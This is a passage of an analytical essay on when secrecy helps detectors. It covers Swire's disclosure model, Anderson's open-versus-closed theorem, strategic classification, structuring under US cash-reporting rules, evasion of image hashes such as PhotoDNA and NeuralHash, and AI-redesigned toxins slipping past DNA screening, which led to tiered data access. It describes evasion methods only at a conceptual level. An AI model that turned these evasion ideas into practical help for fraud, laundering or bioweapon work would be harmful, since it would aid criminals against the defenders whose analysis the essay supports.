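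How useful a secret is to the defender therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell each other. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) reduces these to how closely each attack resembles a first attack, and also asks whether openness leads the owner to improve the defence in the longer run. He arranges the effects of disclosure in a two-by-two grid, by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Where disclosure mainly helps defenders, he calls it the open source paradigm, and where it mainly helps attackers, the military paradigm. If it helps both a great deal, the problem is sharing information with the right people. If it helps neither much, the information is in effect already public.

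Attackers can try to break a cipher on the internet as many times as they like with little effort, and codebreakers publish their results. Swire explains that the cipher survives because each new key makes a repeated attack like a first attack. Someone who steals Bob's key learns nothing that helps them read Alice's messages. The table applies Swire's questions to this cipher, to a fraud filter that declines payments immediately, and to a monitoring system that alerts only the bank's investigators.

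| Question | Cipher with a published algorithm | Filter that declines at once | Silent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers try repeatedly? | Yes, on every message they intercept | Yes, with every stolen card | Yes |
| What do they learn each time? | Nothing about other users' keys | Whether this payment passed | Little, until investigators act |
| Do they share it? | Yes, in papers and software | Often, though another bank may use other limits | They have little to share |
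| Does disclosure improve the defence? | Greatly, since experts can test an algorithm that many people use | It helps to fix errors, but not the overlap between fraud and honest spending | The same |

Swire's argument for secrecy is much weaker for a filter that declines payments at once than for silent monitoring. Such a filter works like the pit. Thieves can find its limit by trying, so hiding the limit only delays them. Swire put intrusion detection and digital wiretaps in the same class as the camera, and thought the arguments for openness about firewalls and packaged software did not apply to them. A bank can make its filter more like silent monitoring by letting some suspicious payments through and investigating them afterwards, but it then bears the losses on those payments.

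Secrecy can still be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers. Swire's interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow someone else's step-by-step instructions and don't know how to continue if a step fails. Secrecy works better against these attackers than against an enemy government, so an operator has to know which kind of attacker to expect.

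The model uses only rankings of high and low, not numbers. In his review *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that the amount attackers learn from each attempt is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. An operator who underestimates it will expect a secret to last for weeks when attackers may uncover it in a day. Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate and said that surveillance was the one clear case. He also conceded that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers can manage with a version that is good enough. Fraud fits that description rather well, since a thief needs only an amount that goes through, not the exact limit.

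### Does openness help both sides equally?

Swire's grid treats help to attackers and help to defenders as separate quantities. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions they cancel. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), started from models of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Suppose that bug $i$ survives $t$ hours of random testing with probability $e^{-E_i t}$, where $E_i$ is higher for bugs that show themselves more often. Testers find the conspicuous bugs early and the obscure ones slowly. In a large system with many bugs, the failure rate after $t$ hours comes out at roughly

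$$E \approx \frac{K}{t},$$

where $K$ depends on how good the code was to begin with. Now suppose that closing the source makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. The defenders' $t$ hours of testing are then worth only $t/\lambda$, so they leave more bugs in place. But each hour of an attacker's search is also worth only $1/\lambda$ of an hour, and the rate at which attackers succeed is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}.$$

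If $K$ is 1 and the defenders test an open system for 10,000 hours, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug. If closing the system makes bugs 100 times harder to find, 10,000 hours of testing is only as effective as 100 hours on the open system. Someone with the source would then find a remaining bug in about 100 hours, but an attacker without it again needs about 10,000.

A company might hope to do better by letting its own staff test with the source while attackers work without it, which would cut the attackers' success rate by the full factor $\lambda$. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear for a mass-market product. A few dozen employees do the early testing, but tens of thousands of outside users then test the product without the source, and their combined effort eventually outweighs the employees' even if $\lambda$ is 100.

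A fraud filter has no such crowd of friendly testers. Honest customers don't try out stolen cards, so the bank's staff do nearly all of the friendly testing, with full knowledge of the rules. If they test seriously, secrecy gives them an advantage that a software company would lose. The calculation also assumes that defenders remove the bugs they find, which they can't do when the weakness is an overlap between fraudulent and honest spending. Anderson's symmetry is therefore a reason to worry less about publishing the filter's code, where staff can fix the errors, but not about publishing its limits.

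Anderson himself thought that openness can make a difference in practice. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled that his theorem dismayed people because they took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. Much of the original paper is about what breaks the symmetry between the two. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can check whether it applies to open code by reading it, but testing a closed product takes longer. Owners also differ in how fast they act on reports. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months to repair a flaw before publication, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

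Another of his asymmetries concerns systems with very many obscure bugs. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of random testing to find. An attacker needs only one of them, which takes about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about a thousand bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 0.1%. Spam messages and fraudulent purchases have similarly large numbers of variants, which favours the attacker whether or not the system is open. Secrecy can lengthen the attacker's search, but the defender still can't realistically find every variant first.

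### When changing costs more than it gains

A parent who buys books because a school counts them is reacting to a rule, like the thief who spends $490. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses the parent as its example. Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school, so the number looks useful for choosing pupils. Once parents know it counts, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues asked whether an institution could publish its rule, expect this behaviour, and still decide correctly.

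They describe a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which gives $+1$ to people it accepts and $-1$ to those it rejects. The Contestant knows $f$ and may change features $x$ into $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the Contestant changes whenever the cheapest acceptable $y$ costs less than 2, and otherwise stays put. Writing $\Delta(x)$ for the features after any change, and $h(x)$ for the correct decision about the original features, the Jury wants to maximise

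$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\right],$$

which is the share of people in the population $\mathcal{D}$ about whom it ends up being right.

In an invented example, a school wants families with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.1. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in, because 20 would cost as much as acceptance is worth. If the school publishes a minimum of 51, every family with at least 32 books gets in. If it instead publishes a minimum of 70, a family with 51 books buys 19 more and gets in, while a family with 50 would need 20 and doesn't buy them. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, although everyone knows the rule and many people game it. However, deserving families with fewer than 70 books have to buy some they don't want.

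This is a serious answer to the claim that whoever knows the boundary can defeat the detector, but it works only if evaders lose something by changing their behavior. If books were free, every family would reach any minimum, and no adjustment would help. The same is true of thieves who can split a $900 purchase in two without losing anything. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how much a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link to malicious software, for instance, is a large loss because it defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when people gamed the system only a little and the estimates were wrong. Publishing a feature is therefore much less risky when evaders would lose a lot by faking it than when they can change it without loss.

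The calculation also becomes hard when the costs have a complicated structure. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for "separable" costs of the form $c(x,y) = \max\{0,\, c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$. The books are an example, since the cost of going from 50 to 70 is the difference between the prices of the two collections. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a rule that small changes can't improve is intractable in general, under a similar assumption. A bank that wanted to publish a gaming-proof filter might have no practical way to calculate one.

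Keeping the rule secret does not necessarily help, though. Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when people respond to an imperfect guess at a hidden rule. They define the "price of opacity" as a gaming-resistant classifier's prediction error when it is hidden, minus its error when it is public. They also give a condition that guarantees this difference is positive, in which case an institution interested only in accuracy should publish the rule.

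The school example shows how secrecy can do this damage. Suppose the school keeps its minimum of 70 books but hides it, and parents conclude from their neighbours' experience that the minimum is 60. Families with 51 to 59 books buy just enough to reach 60, and families with 60 to 69 buy nothing. The school rejects all these families, though it wanted them. If parents guess 80 instead, the school loses families with 51 to 60 books, who decide they can't afford to try. The school would have made no mistakes if it had published the minimum of 70. It could also have avoided mistakes by setting the minimum at 51 and keeping the rule so secret that no parent suspected books mattered. Partial secrecy causes mistakes because the school sets its minimum to allow for gaming, but parents who guess the minimum wrongly don't buy the number of books it expected.

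Credit scoring, which Ghalme and colleagues give as an example of a hidden rule, fits this account well. Honest borrowers want to meet the lender's standard, and the lender loses good business if they misjudge that standard. The account fits fraud detection less well, because very few honest customers plan their purchases around the fraud filter, and a bank benefits when thieves guess wrongly. The price of opacity is therefore a good argument for telling applicants what a lender looks for, but only a modest one for telling card users what triggers an alert.

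### A public threshold and a confidential report

US rules on cash and money laundering combine a published boundary with a secret one. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations as of late 2025, a bank must report cash transactions by one customer that total more than $10,000 in a business day. This figure is public, and the obvious way to evade the rule is to deposit $9,500 today and $9,500 tomorrow.

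Congress responded in 1986 by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring, even if the customer earned the money honestly. In Hardt and colleagues' terms, the law leaves the boundary public and raises the cost of crossing it. It also makes evasion informative. A single deposit of $12,000 may mean nothing, but a run of deposits just under $10,000 suggests that somebody knows the rule and wants to avoid it.

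A rule about intentions is hard to apply fairly, however, because a small shop that deposits $9,500 may simply have taken in that much that day. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. The tax authorities later seized money from small businesses over patterns of deposits, often without evidence of any other crime. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to cases where the money came from an illegal source or the owner was concealing another crime. In October 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, issued guidance saying that banks don't have to report a customer as suspicious for transactions close to $10,000 unless they have some reason to suspect structuring.

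Banks' suspicious activity reports are confidential. A bank generally has to file one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime or evasion of the reporting rules. It usually has 30 days to file after detecting the activity, and it may not tell the customer or any other unauthorised person that the report exists. The duty to report is public, and so are long official lists of warning signs, such as unexplained transfers or a business that handles more cash than it should. But banks keep the exact settings of their monitoring software secret.

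This is close to Swire's hidden camera. A launderer whose deposit goes through doesn't know whether the bank accepted it as normal or reported it to the Treasury, so the launderer learns much less from repeated attempts than from a filter that immediately declines suspicious deposits. But if the bank later closes the account, the launderer can guess why.

For years, confidentiality kept suspicious activity reports from launderers, but it also kept the public from seeing how little often came of them. In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked reports. The reports showed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported. A regulator could have published figures on what happened after banks filed reports without revealing any customer or monitoring threshold.

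### How long image-matching designs stayed secret

A bank runs its monitoring on its own computers, but other detectors have to run in many places, which makes their designs harder to keep secret. Three systems for recognising known images of child sexual abuse show the difference. Each computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed to change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. It then compares the fingerprint with a confidential list of fingerprints from images investigators have already identified.

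Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA in 2009. Microsoft licensed it free to qualified organisations but restricted access to the algorithm. Microsoft and Farid had described the general approach, but the details stayed secret for roughly twelve years. In 2021 a copy of the software leaked, and Neal Krawetz, a specialist in image forensics, published an account of how the algorithm worked. Later that year Anish Athalye, who had also worked on the attacks against the ICLR defences, trained a neural network to turn PhotoDNA fingerprints back into small, blurry versions of the original pictures, which Microsoft had assured users was impossible. Secrecy seems to have delayed attackers for years, but it also delayed the discovery that the fingerprints were sensitive.

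Facebook took the opposite course with PDQ and published its code and a technical description in August 2019. PDQ gives each image a 256-bit fingerprint, and the documentation suggests treating two images as a match if their fingerprints differ by no more than 31 bits. The reference lists remain confidential, so the code doesn't reveal which images are on them. Publication still helps evaders, because anyone can measure privately how many bits of a fingerprint an edit changes. But it also lets small charities and websites adopt PDQ without a licence, and lets outside researchers test it. StopNCII, which helps people block the spread of their intimate images, uses PDQ so that they can share only a fingerprint and keep the picture on their own device.

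Researchers have since found serious weaknesses in both. In 2022 Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye reported that they could alter more than 99.9% of test images so that PDQ and several other published algorithms no longer matched them, while the pictures looked much the same. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos and colleagues attacked both PhotoDNA and PDQ, and altered images so that they falsely matched the fingerprint of an unrelated picture. These experiments suggest that years of restriction did not leave PhotoDNA with a fundamentally stronger design than PDQ. They don't show how often offenders evade either system, and many people who repost old images may not try.

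Apple's NeuralHash stayed secret for the shortest time. On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs before uploading them to iCloud. Thirteen days later, on 18 August, a developer posted instructions for extracting the NeuralHash neural network from the phone's software and running it elsewhere. Within hours another researcher had produced two different images with the same fingerprint. The network had been on phones since a software update in December 2020, but people had no reason to look for it until the announcement about eight months later.

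Apple had partly prepared for this. Under its published threat model, an account needed about 30 matches before anyone could review it, and a second, different perceptual hash would run only on Apple's servers. A person who had extracted NeuralHash could make a false match on the phone but couldn't test it against the second hash. After the extraction, Apple pointed to these protections and described the version on phones as unfinished. It dropped the plan in December 2022, after strong criticism that focused far more on privacy and government pressure than on the broken hash.

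Swire later compared the erosion of secrecy to radioactive decay, calling it a "half-life of secrets", according to Centrum Balticum's *Open source volunteer research networks*. The comparison is a little misleading for these systems because the erosion of a detector's secrecy, unlike radioactive decay, depends on who can examine it. PhotoDNA stayed secret for years among licensees who had agreed to protect it. NeuralHash was on hundreds of millions of phones, and any owner could take one apart. Kerckhoffs feared the same situation when he wrote about systems that soldiers carry into battle. An operator who wants to keep a detector's details secret has to keep them on machines it controls. Even then, the people the detector examines may be able to learn a good deal from its results.

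### Learning a secret profile from its results

In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at MIT, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss (2002) worked out how far such learning could go against CAPS, a system that US airports used to select passengers for closer inspection. CAPS compared each traveller with a secret profile and singled out those with the highest scores, along with a few people chosen at random. The government kept the profile secret because it believed criminals could otherwise defeat the system easily.

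Chakrabarti and Strauss replied that secrecy could not protect the profile, because passengers notice when staff search their bags or take them aside. A group can therefore send its members on harmless journeys to learn which of them the profile tends not to flag, without knowing what the profile contains.

Chakrabarti and Strauss illustrate the effect with an airport that can inspect 8% of passengers closely. If it picks them all at random, everyone faces an 8% chance of inspection on every trip, whatever happened on earlier trips. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, a person the profile overlooks faces only a 2% chance, so a group that has found such a person faces a quarter of the risk it would under random selection. They concluded that the profiling system was less secure than purely random searches.

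That conclusion does not hold for every use of profiles, because it depends on the attackers being organised and patient. Chakrabarti and Strauss accepted that even a crude profile might catch many individuals acting alone, who have no colleagues to send instead. They also assumed that someone the system had not flagged before would probably pass again. This was plausible for CAPS, because the Justice Department reviewed the profile only periodically, so it presumably stayed the same for long stretches. A bank that retrains its fraud filter every week would give thieves less time to use what they had learned, though the new filter would probably resemble the old one.

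Whether passengers can see the result matters as much as the profile does. Until September 2001, CAPS affected only checked luggage, which staff could in principle scan out of the passenger's sight. After that, the authorities also used it to select passengers for questioning and body searches, which are obvious to the person selected. An airport has to act before the plane leaves, so it can't wait 30 days and send a confidential report as a bank can. It can make each result less informative by choosing more passengers at random, but that leaves fewer inspectors for people who fit the profile.

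## The case for withholding hazardous information

The $500 limit in a bank's fraud filter is worth hiding only while the bank uses the filter, because thieves could do nothing with the number afterwards. Companies that make DNA to order hold sequences that let them recognise the genes for dangerous toxins. A sequence good enough for this is also part of what someone would need to make the toxin, so it would be just as dangerous if every company stopped screening.

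People who hold the third view on disclosure ask what a reader could do with a piece of information, whether or not a detector depends on it. They can agree with Kerckhoffs about ciphers and with Park and Park about software bugs, and still refuse to publish a particular sequence. This is partly why SecureDNA keeps its list of hazards secret, and why AI developers withhold some of the questions they use to test their models' knowledge of weapons.

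### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, a well-prepared developer who hears that a fission bomb is possible may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts, because pointing out the most effective of the many ways to do harm saves an attacker a long search.

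A DNA company can explain how its software compares sequences without releasing any hazardous data. But announcing that the software tends to miss one particular toxin creates an attention hazard, even if the toxin's sequence has been in public databases for years.

Bostrom catalogued these hazards without judging how serious they are compared with the benefits of knowledge. His definition is too broad to serve as a rule for publication, because many facts in biology could help somebody do harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest ways to narrow it. Information should count as highly hazardous only if it adds a good deal to what is already widely available. If a dangerous project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to find is the most hazardous, and it may be a laboratory skill that nobody writes down.

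The hazard also depends on who might misuse the information. In a hypothetical example, ten state weapons programmes and a thousand individuals want to know a certain method. Nine of the programmes could work it out themselves, but only five of the individuals could. Publishing the method would therefore give it to one more programme and 995 more individuals. That changes little if only governments have the equipment to use the method, but it could be a disaster if anyone with a small laboratory can use it, even though experts can find the method easily.

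Lewis and colleagues want researchers to release information in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. Swire's grid rests on a similar comparison, but a mistake in biology could do far more harm than a mistake about a firewall. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it usually does more damage than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable. Caution can therefore be self-defeating, because secrecy may stop the research that would reduce the uncertainty.

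### How hazardous content differs from a key

The owner of a leaked key can replace it, which makes the old key useless, but nobody can replace a virus's genome. The genome is the same in every laboratory, and once its sequence is public, it stays public for as long as the virus is dangerous. Kerckhoffs required that a system be able to fall into enemy hands without causing inconvenience, and a hazardous sequence can't meet that requirement.

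Other people may also discover hazardous information without a leak. A secret key is random and can't be inferred from anything else, but a toxin's gene is present in the organism that makes the toxin. Anyone who isolates the organism can read the gene, and researchers who study related organisms may find something similar. Withholding such information may therefore keep it secret only until another competent group investigates the same question.

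Keeping a hazardous sequence secret can slow defence as well as attack, which counts in favour of disclosure. People who develop vaccines and antitoxins may need the same sequence as people who want to make a weapon. A bank's key is different because no honest outsider needs it, so hiding it harms nobody.

Withholding hazardous information is therefore a poor kind of secrecy by the standards of cryptography. Its supporters can accept this and still think it worthwhile if it keeps the information from enough people for long enough. Whether it does depends on the details of each case, and three decisions in biology show how it has worked out.

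### The influenza papers, 2011–2012

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the bird flu virus H5N1 contagious in mammals. H5N1 does not spread easily between people, but World Health Organization figures cited by Lewis and colleagues show 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist with laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion as Fouchier through a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

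In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government said it would find a way to show the full papers to people with a legitimate need. By then Fouchier's talk and the press had already spread the idea, so redaction could withhold only the data.

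The access scheme proved too hard to set up in time. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that redacting these papers was not workable. Deciding who should see the details would have raised difficult national and international questions. Health officials also wanted the information soon, because knowing which mutations to look for could help them monitor the virus in birds.

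The board reversed its advice at the end of March, after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Its main reasons were that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence suggested knowing the mutations would help with surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, which made it look less dangerous than early reports had suggested. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

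This does not prove that the details were harmless. A third of the board still opposed publishing one of the papers, and nobody had built the middle option that the original advice relied on. Lewis and colleagues say that the arguments remain largely unresolved. They also suggest thinking of nature as one of the adversaries, because secrecy makes the wild virus harder to monitor, even though publication helps people who might misuse the virus deliberately.

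The dispute also drew attention to the research. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who sees someone hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. After months of argument over two influenza papers, anyone interested in biological weapons must have known which papers to read. Lewis and colleagues therefore want scientists to consider the hazard before they do an experiment, when they can still change the plan quietly.

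Researchers cannot always foresee that a result will be hazardous. In 2001, Australian researchers seeking a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Other scientists at the same institution argued that the team could have predicted the result. The Australian government decided that publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make the same mistake with a more dangerous virus. Some experts later credited the paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs.

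### The botulinum sequence, 2013

In 2013 a research group reported a new type of botulinum toxin. According to the group's two papers, the toxin's gene differed substantially from those of the seven known types, and existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. The researchers would normally have had to put the gene sequence in a public database, but they asked the journal for permission to withhold it. The journal agreed because no antitoxin was available.

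This case seems to support secrecy in some ways, because the researchers acted before publication, withheld only the sequence, and avoided a long public fight. But the lack of an antitoxin was also a reason to give more laboratories the sequence so they could work on one. Lewis and colleagues explain that withholding the sequence severely limited the number of groups that could develop a treatment.

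Other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria and found, contrary to the original reports, that the toxin was a hybrid with regions resembling two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The danger that had justified the secrecy was therefore much smaller than it had seemed, and the secrecy had made the error harder to find. Outsiders corrected the hazard assessment, much as an outsider might find a bug in the spam filter that its owner had missed.

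Paul Keim, who had chaired the US advisory board during the influenza dispute, wrote in a commentary that scientists have a duty to let others counter a potential harm. He added that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. A group that discovers something hazardous and also controls access to it gains a head start on its rivals, so its decisions about who may see the material will be hard to trust even without proof of bad motives.

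Better access might have avoided most of this damage. The laboratories that corrected the error needed the material soon enough to test the claim before other people relied on it, but they did not need the sequence to be public.

### AI and the rewriting of proteins

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project had to deal with both dangerous designs and a detector's weaknesses. Most companies that make DNA to order compare each request with sequences that code for known toxins and parts of viruses. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose sequence largely determines its shape and therefore what it does, but different sequences can produce nearly the same shape. A screening tool that looks for familiar sequences can therefore miss an unfamiliar one that may work the same way, much as a spam filter that looks for "cheap" misses "che4p".

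In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, tested this weakness while preparing for a workshop. They used freely available AI tools to design thousands of variants of the toxin ricin. Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the screening tools, ran 10,000 of them through his software, and almost all got through, he told The Tech in *Preventing the next bioweapon*. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, dates the early study to 27 October 2023. A White House biosecurity official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, the computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

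The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October. It covered 72 proteins of concern (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and about 76,000 AI-generated designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers tested them against four screening tools and used computer predictions to estimate how realistic each design was and how closely its shape would match the original protein's, since a tool does no harm by passing a protein that wouldn't work.

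The tools recognised nearly all the original proteins, but they varied widely on the redesigned ones. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that before the patches some tools flagged barely any of the designs most likely to work. The team's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the average detection rate for these designs was 97% after the patches. The four tools' developers had repaired much of the weakness, which makes this a better case for confidential reporting than the spam filter, which faces endless misspellings.

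The 97% figure does not directly measure how many toxins a criminal could obtain. The researchers did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory, so they don't know how many would be toxic. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to keep a protein functional while changing it enough to evade the patched software. Its use of harmless proteins also shows that researchers can sometimes study a hazard without creating it.

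### Waiting for a patch

The Microsoft team kept its findings confidential while the tools' developers worked on repairs. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, had looked at the paper and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it. The team explained the problem and the patches to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 member companies and organisations, in about July 2024. The team released the preprint that December and published the *Science* paper ten months later.

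Participants give different accounts of how long the repairs took. Wittmann said in the podcast that all the major screening platforms had patched the vulnerability within a week or two. In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes ten months of confidential work on testing methods and patches. The two accounts probably cover different stages of the work, because the first patches dealt with ricin and the team then had to check whether they also worked for the other proteins. Wittmann said the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how, far longer than the original fix took.

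Computer security has well-known customs for reporting a flaw, but biology has fewer. Piers Millett, who had worked with Lewis on the 2018 paper and then joined the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, proposed some minimum standards. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, says that anyone who finds a flaw in a DNA screening tool should not:

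1. publish it before a patch exists;
2. set an impossible deadline for the patch;
3. keep it from the developer until someone pays for the report;
4. try it out on a tool whose developer or operator has not agreed to the test;
5. create a real biological hazard while studying a hypothetical one.

The first two rules differ in emphasis from the usual practice in computer security, where a researcher often gives the owner about 90 days and then publishes whether or not a repair is ready. The deadline puts pressure on slow owners. This practice is reasonable when early publication may cost a company some money, but much less so when it may help someone obtain a toxin. Yet an owner with no deadline could delay for years, just as the company Anderson's team notified wasted the nine months it was given.

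The rule about consent has a similar drawback. Testing a live ordering system without permission could alarm staff or lead a company to manufacture something dangerous. But if researchers always need permission, the company with the worst screening can refuse. Someone else would need the power to require a test, or at least to receive complaints about companies that won't allow one. Millett acknowledges that it will be much harder to agree on what people should do than on what they should avoid, and calls for a safe and reliable system for reporting flaws.

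A delay is useful only if somebody uses it to make repairs. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, published in July 2026, draws this lesson from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos, an AI model that is good at finding software flaws. Anthropic said that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it later added about 150 organisations. However, partners can find flaws faster than people can repair them. The article suggests that biologists could use a similar period to update DNA screening, check diagnostic tests and decide which medical treatments to develop first.

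Waiting also makes most sense for information about the detector itself. Once every company that screens has installed a patch, knowing that an older version missed a particular design does little to help an evader. The design may still be dangerous, because someone could have it made by a company that doesn't screen, so the Microsoft team still had to decide what to do with its designs after the repairs.

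### Access in tiers

The team first tried leaving out the sensitive details. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the team's first submission because the study was described too vaguely to reproduce. Horvitz said in the podcast that the reviewers wanted some of the withheld information. Their objection was reasonable. If a company claims that its patched software catches 97% of dangerous designs, other scientists should be able to check how it chose the designs and counted the results. They may also want to run a different tool on the same designs.

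The team tried to work out how much each kind of material would add to what anyone could already do with public tools. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, described the comparison in the podcast. The team concluded that it could publish more than it had put in the preprint and divided the remaining material into three tiers. The table gives the risk Alexanian described for each tier and a likely legitimate use.

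| Material | How it might help someone do harm | What an honest researcher could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The redesigned sequences | It saves the work of setting up the AI tools | Test another screening tool on the same designs |
| The sequences with their screening results | It shows which designs passed | Check the detection rates and study what the tools missed |
| The complete software | It makes the whole process easier to repeat | Reproduce the study or test newer screening tools |

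The second tier is more useful to an attacker than the first because it shows which designs the tool misses. Suppose a tool detects 97% of 1,000 designs, so it misses 30. Someone who has only the designs and picks one at random has a 3% chance of picking one the tool misses. Someone who also has the results can choose from those 30. This advantage lasts until the developer changes the tool, but the attacker still doesn't know which designs would make a working toxin.

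A researcher who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material publicly if the risk falls, and there is a process for passing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such a system for an information hazard.

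This middle option was missing in 2012. It also deals with much of the reproducibility problem, since reviewers and competitors can in principle check the work. But ordinary readers still have to trust the people who get access, and confidentiality agreements may make errors awkward to discuss in public. For example, an approved researcher could say that a calculation was wrong but might not be allowed to show the sequence that proved it.

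Horvitz slightly overstates the case in saying that the system provides responsible access "rather than relying on secrecy", because it still relies on every approved person keeping the material secret. If a design leaks, IBBIS can't replace it as a bank can replace a leaked key. Each approval makes the study easier to check but also adds a place from which the material could leak, a trade-off Kerckhoffs also saw in secret military systems.

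Rediscovery limits what the scheme can achieve, because the team built its software from tools that anyone can download. A skilled group or a foreign weapons programme could build something similar without asking IBBIS. The restrictions mainly affect people who could follow a finished procedure but couldn't put one together. Whether the restrictions are worth the inconvenience depends on how many such people there are and how many of them have the laboratory skills to use the result. Nobody knows either number precisely, and both may rise as AI tools become easier to use.

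Gatekeepers can also be biased. A committee may trust a professor at a famous university more readily than an independent researcher or a scientist at a small institution in a poor country. Alexanian said the scheme tries to admit people unless there is a reason to exclude them, and that applicants without an institution can explain their situation. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and invites them to respond. These protections are sensible, but IBBIS also judges the responses. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes IBBIS as a neutral third party. It is certainly more neutral than a laboratory that controls access to its own discovery, but its technical lead helped to write the paper and Microsoft provided the endowment. IBBIS could answer some of this concern by regularly publishing the number of applications and refusals, with the reasons and the applicants'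 countries.

Support for tiered access has since spread beyond a single paper. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers backed a proposal in *Science* for governments to restrict a narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data while keeping most biological data open. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that the researchers compared these restrictions with the rules that let researchers study medical records without making them public. The comparison is apt in one respect, because medical histories, like pathogen data, can't be changed after a leak. Under the proposal, governments would also ensure that the restrictions don't shut out scientists from poorer institutions and countries, and would reassess the rules regularly as AI improves.

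The Microsoft team used the IBBIS route again in July 2026, nine months after the first paper, for a follow-up study. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that the patched tools worked well against current AI design methods, but warned that better methods could make screening by sequence similarity ineffective. They published the paper openly but withheld the supplementary data as a potential information hazard. Other researchers can request the data from IBBIS. The team's continued use of the route is weak evidence about how many outsiders have used it or how fairly the committee has treated them.

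## Can a detector have a real key?

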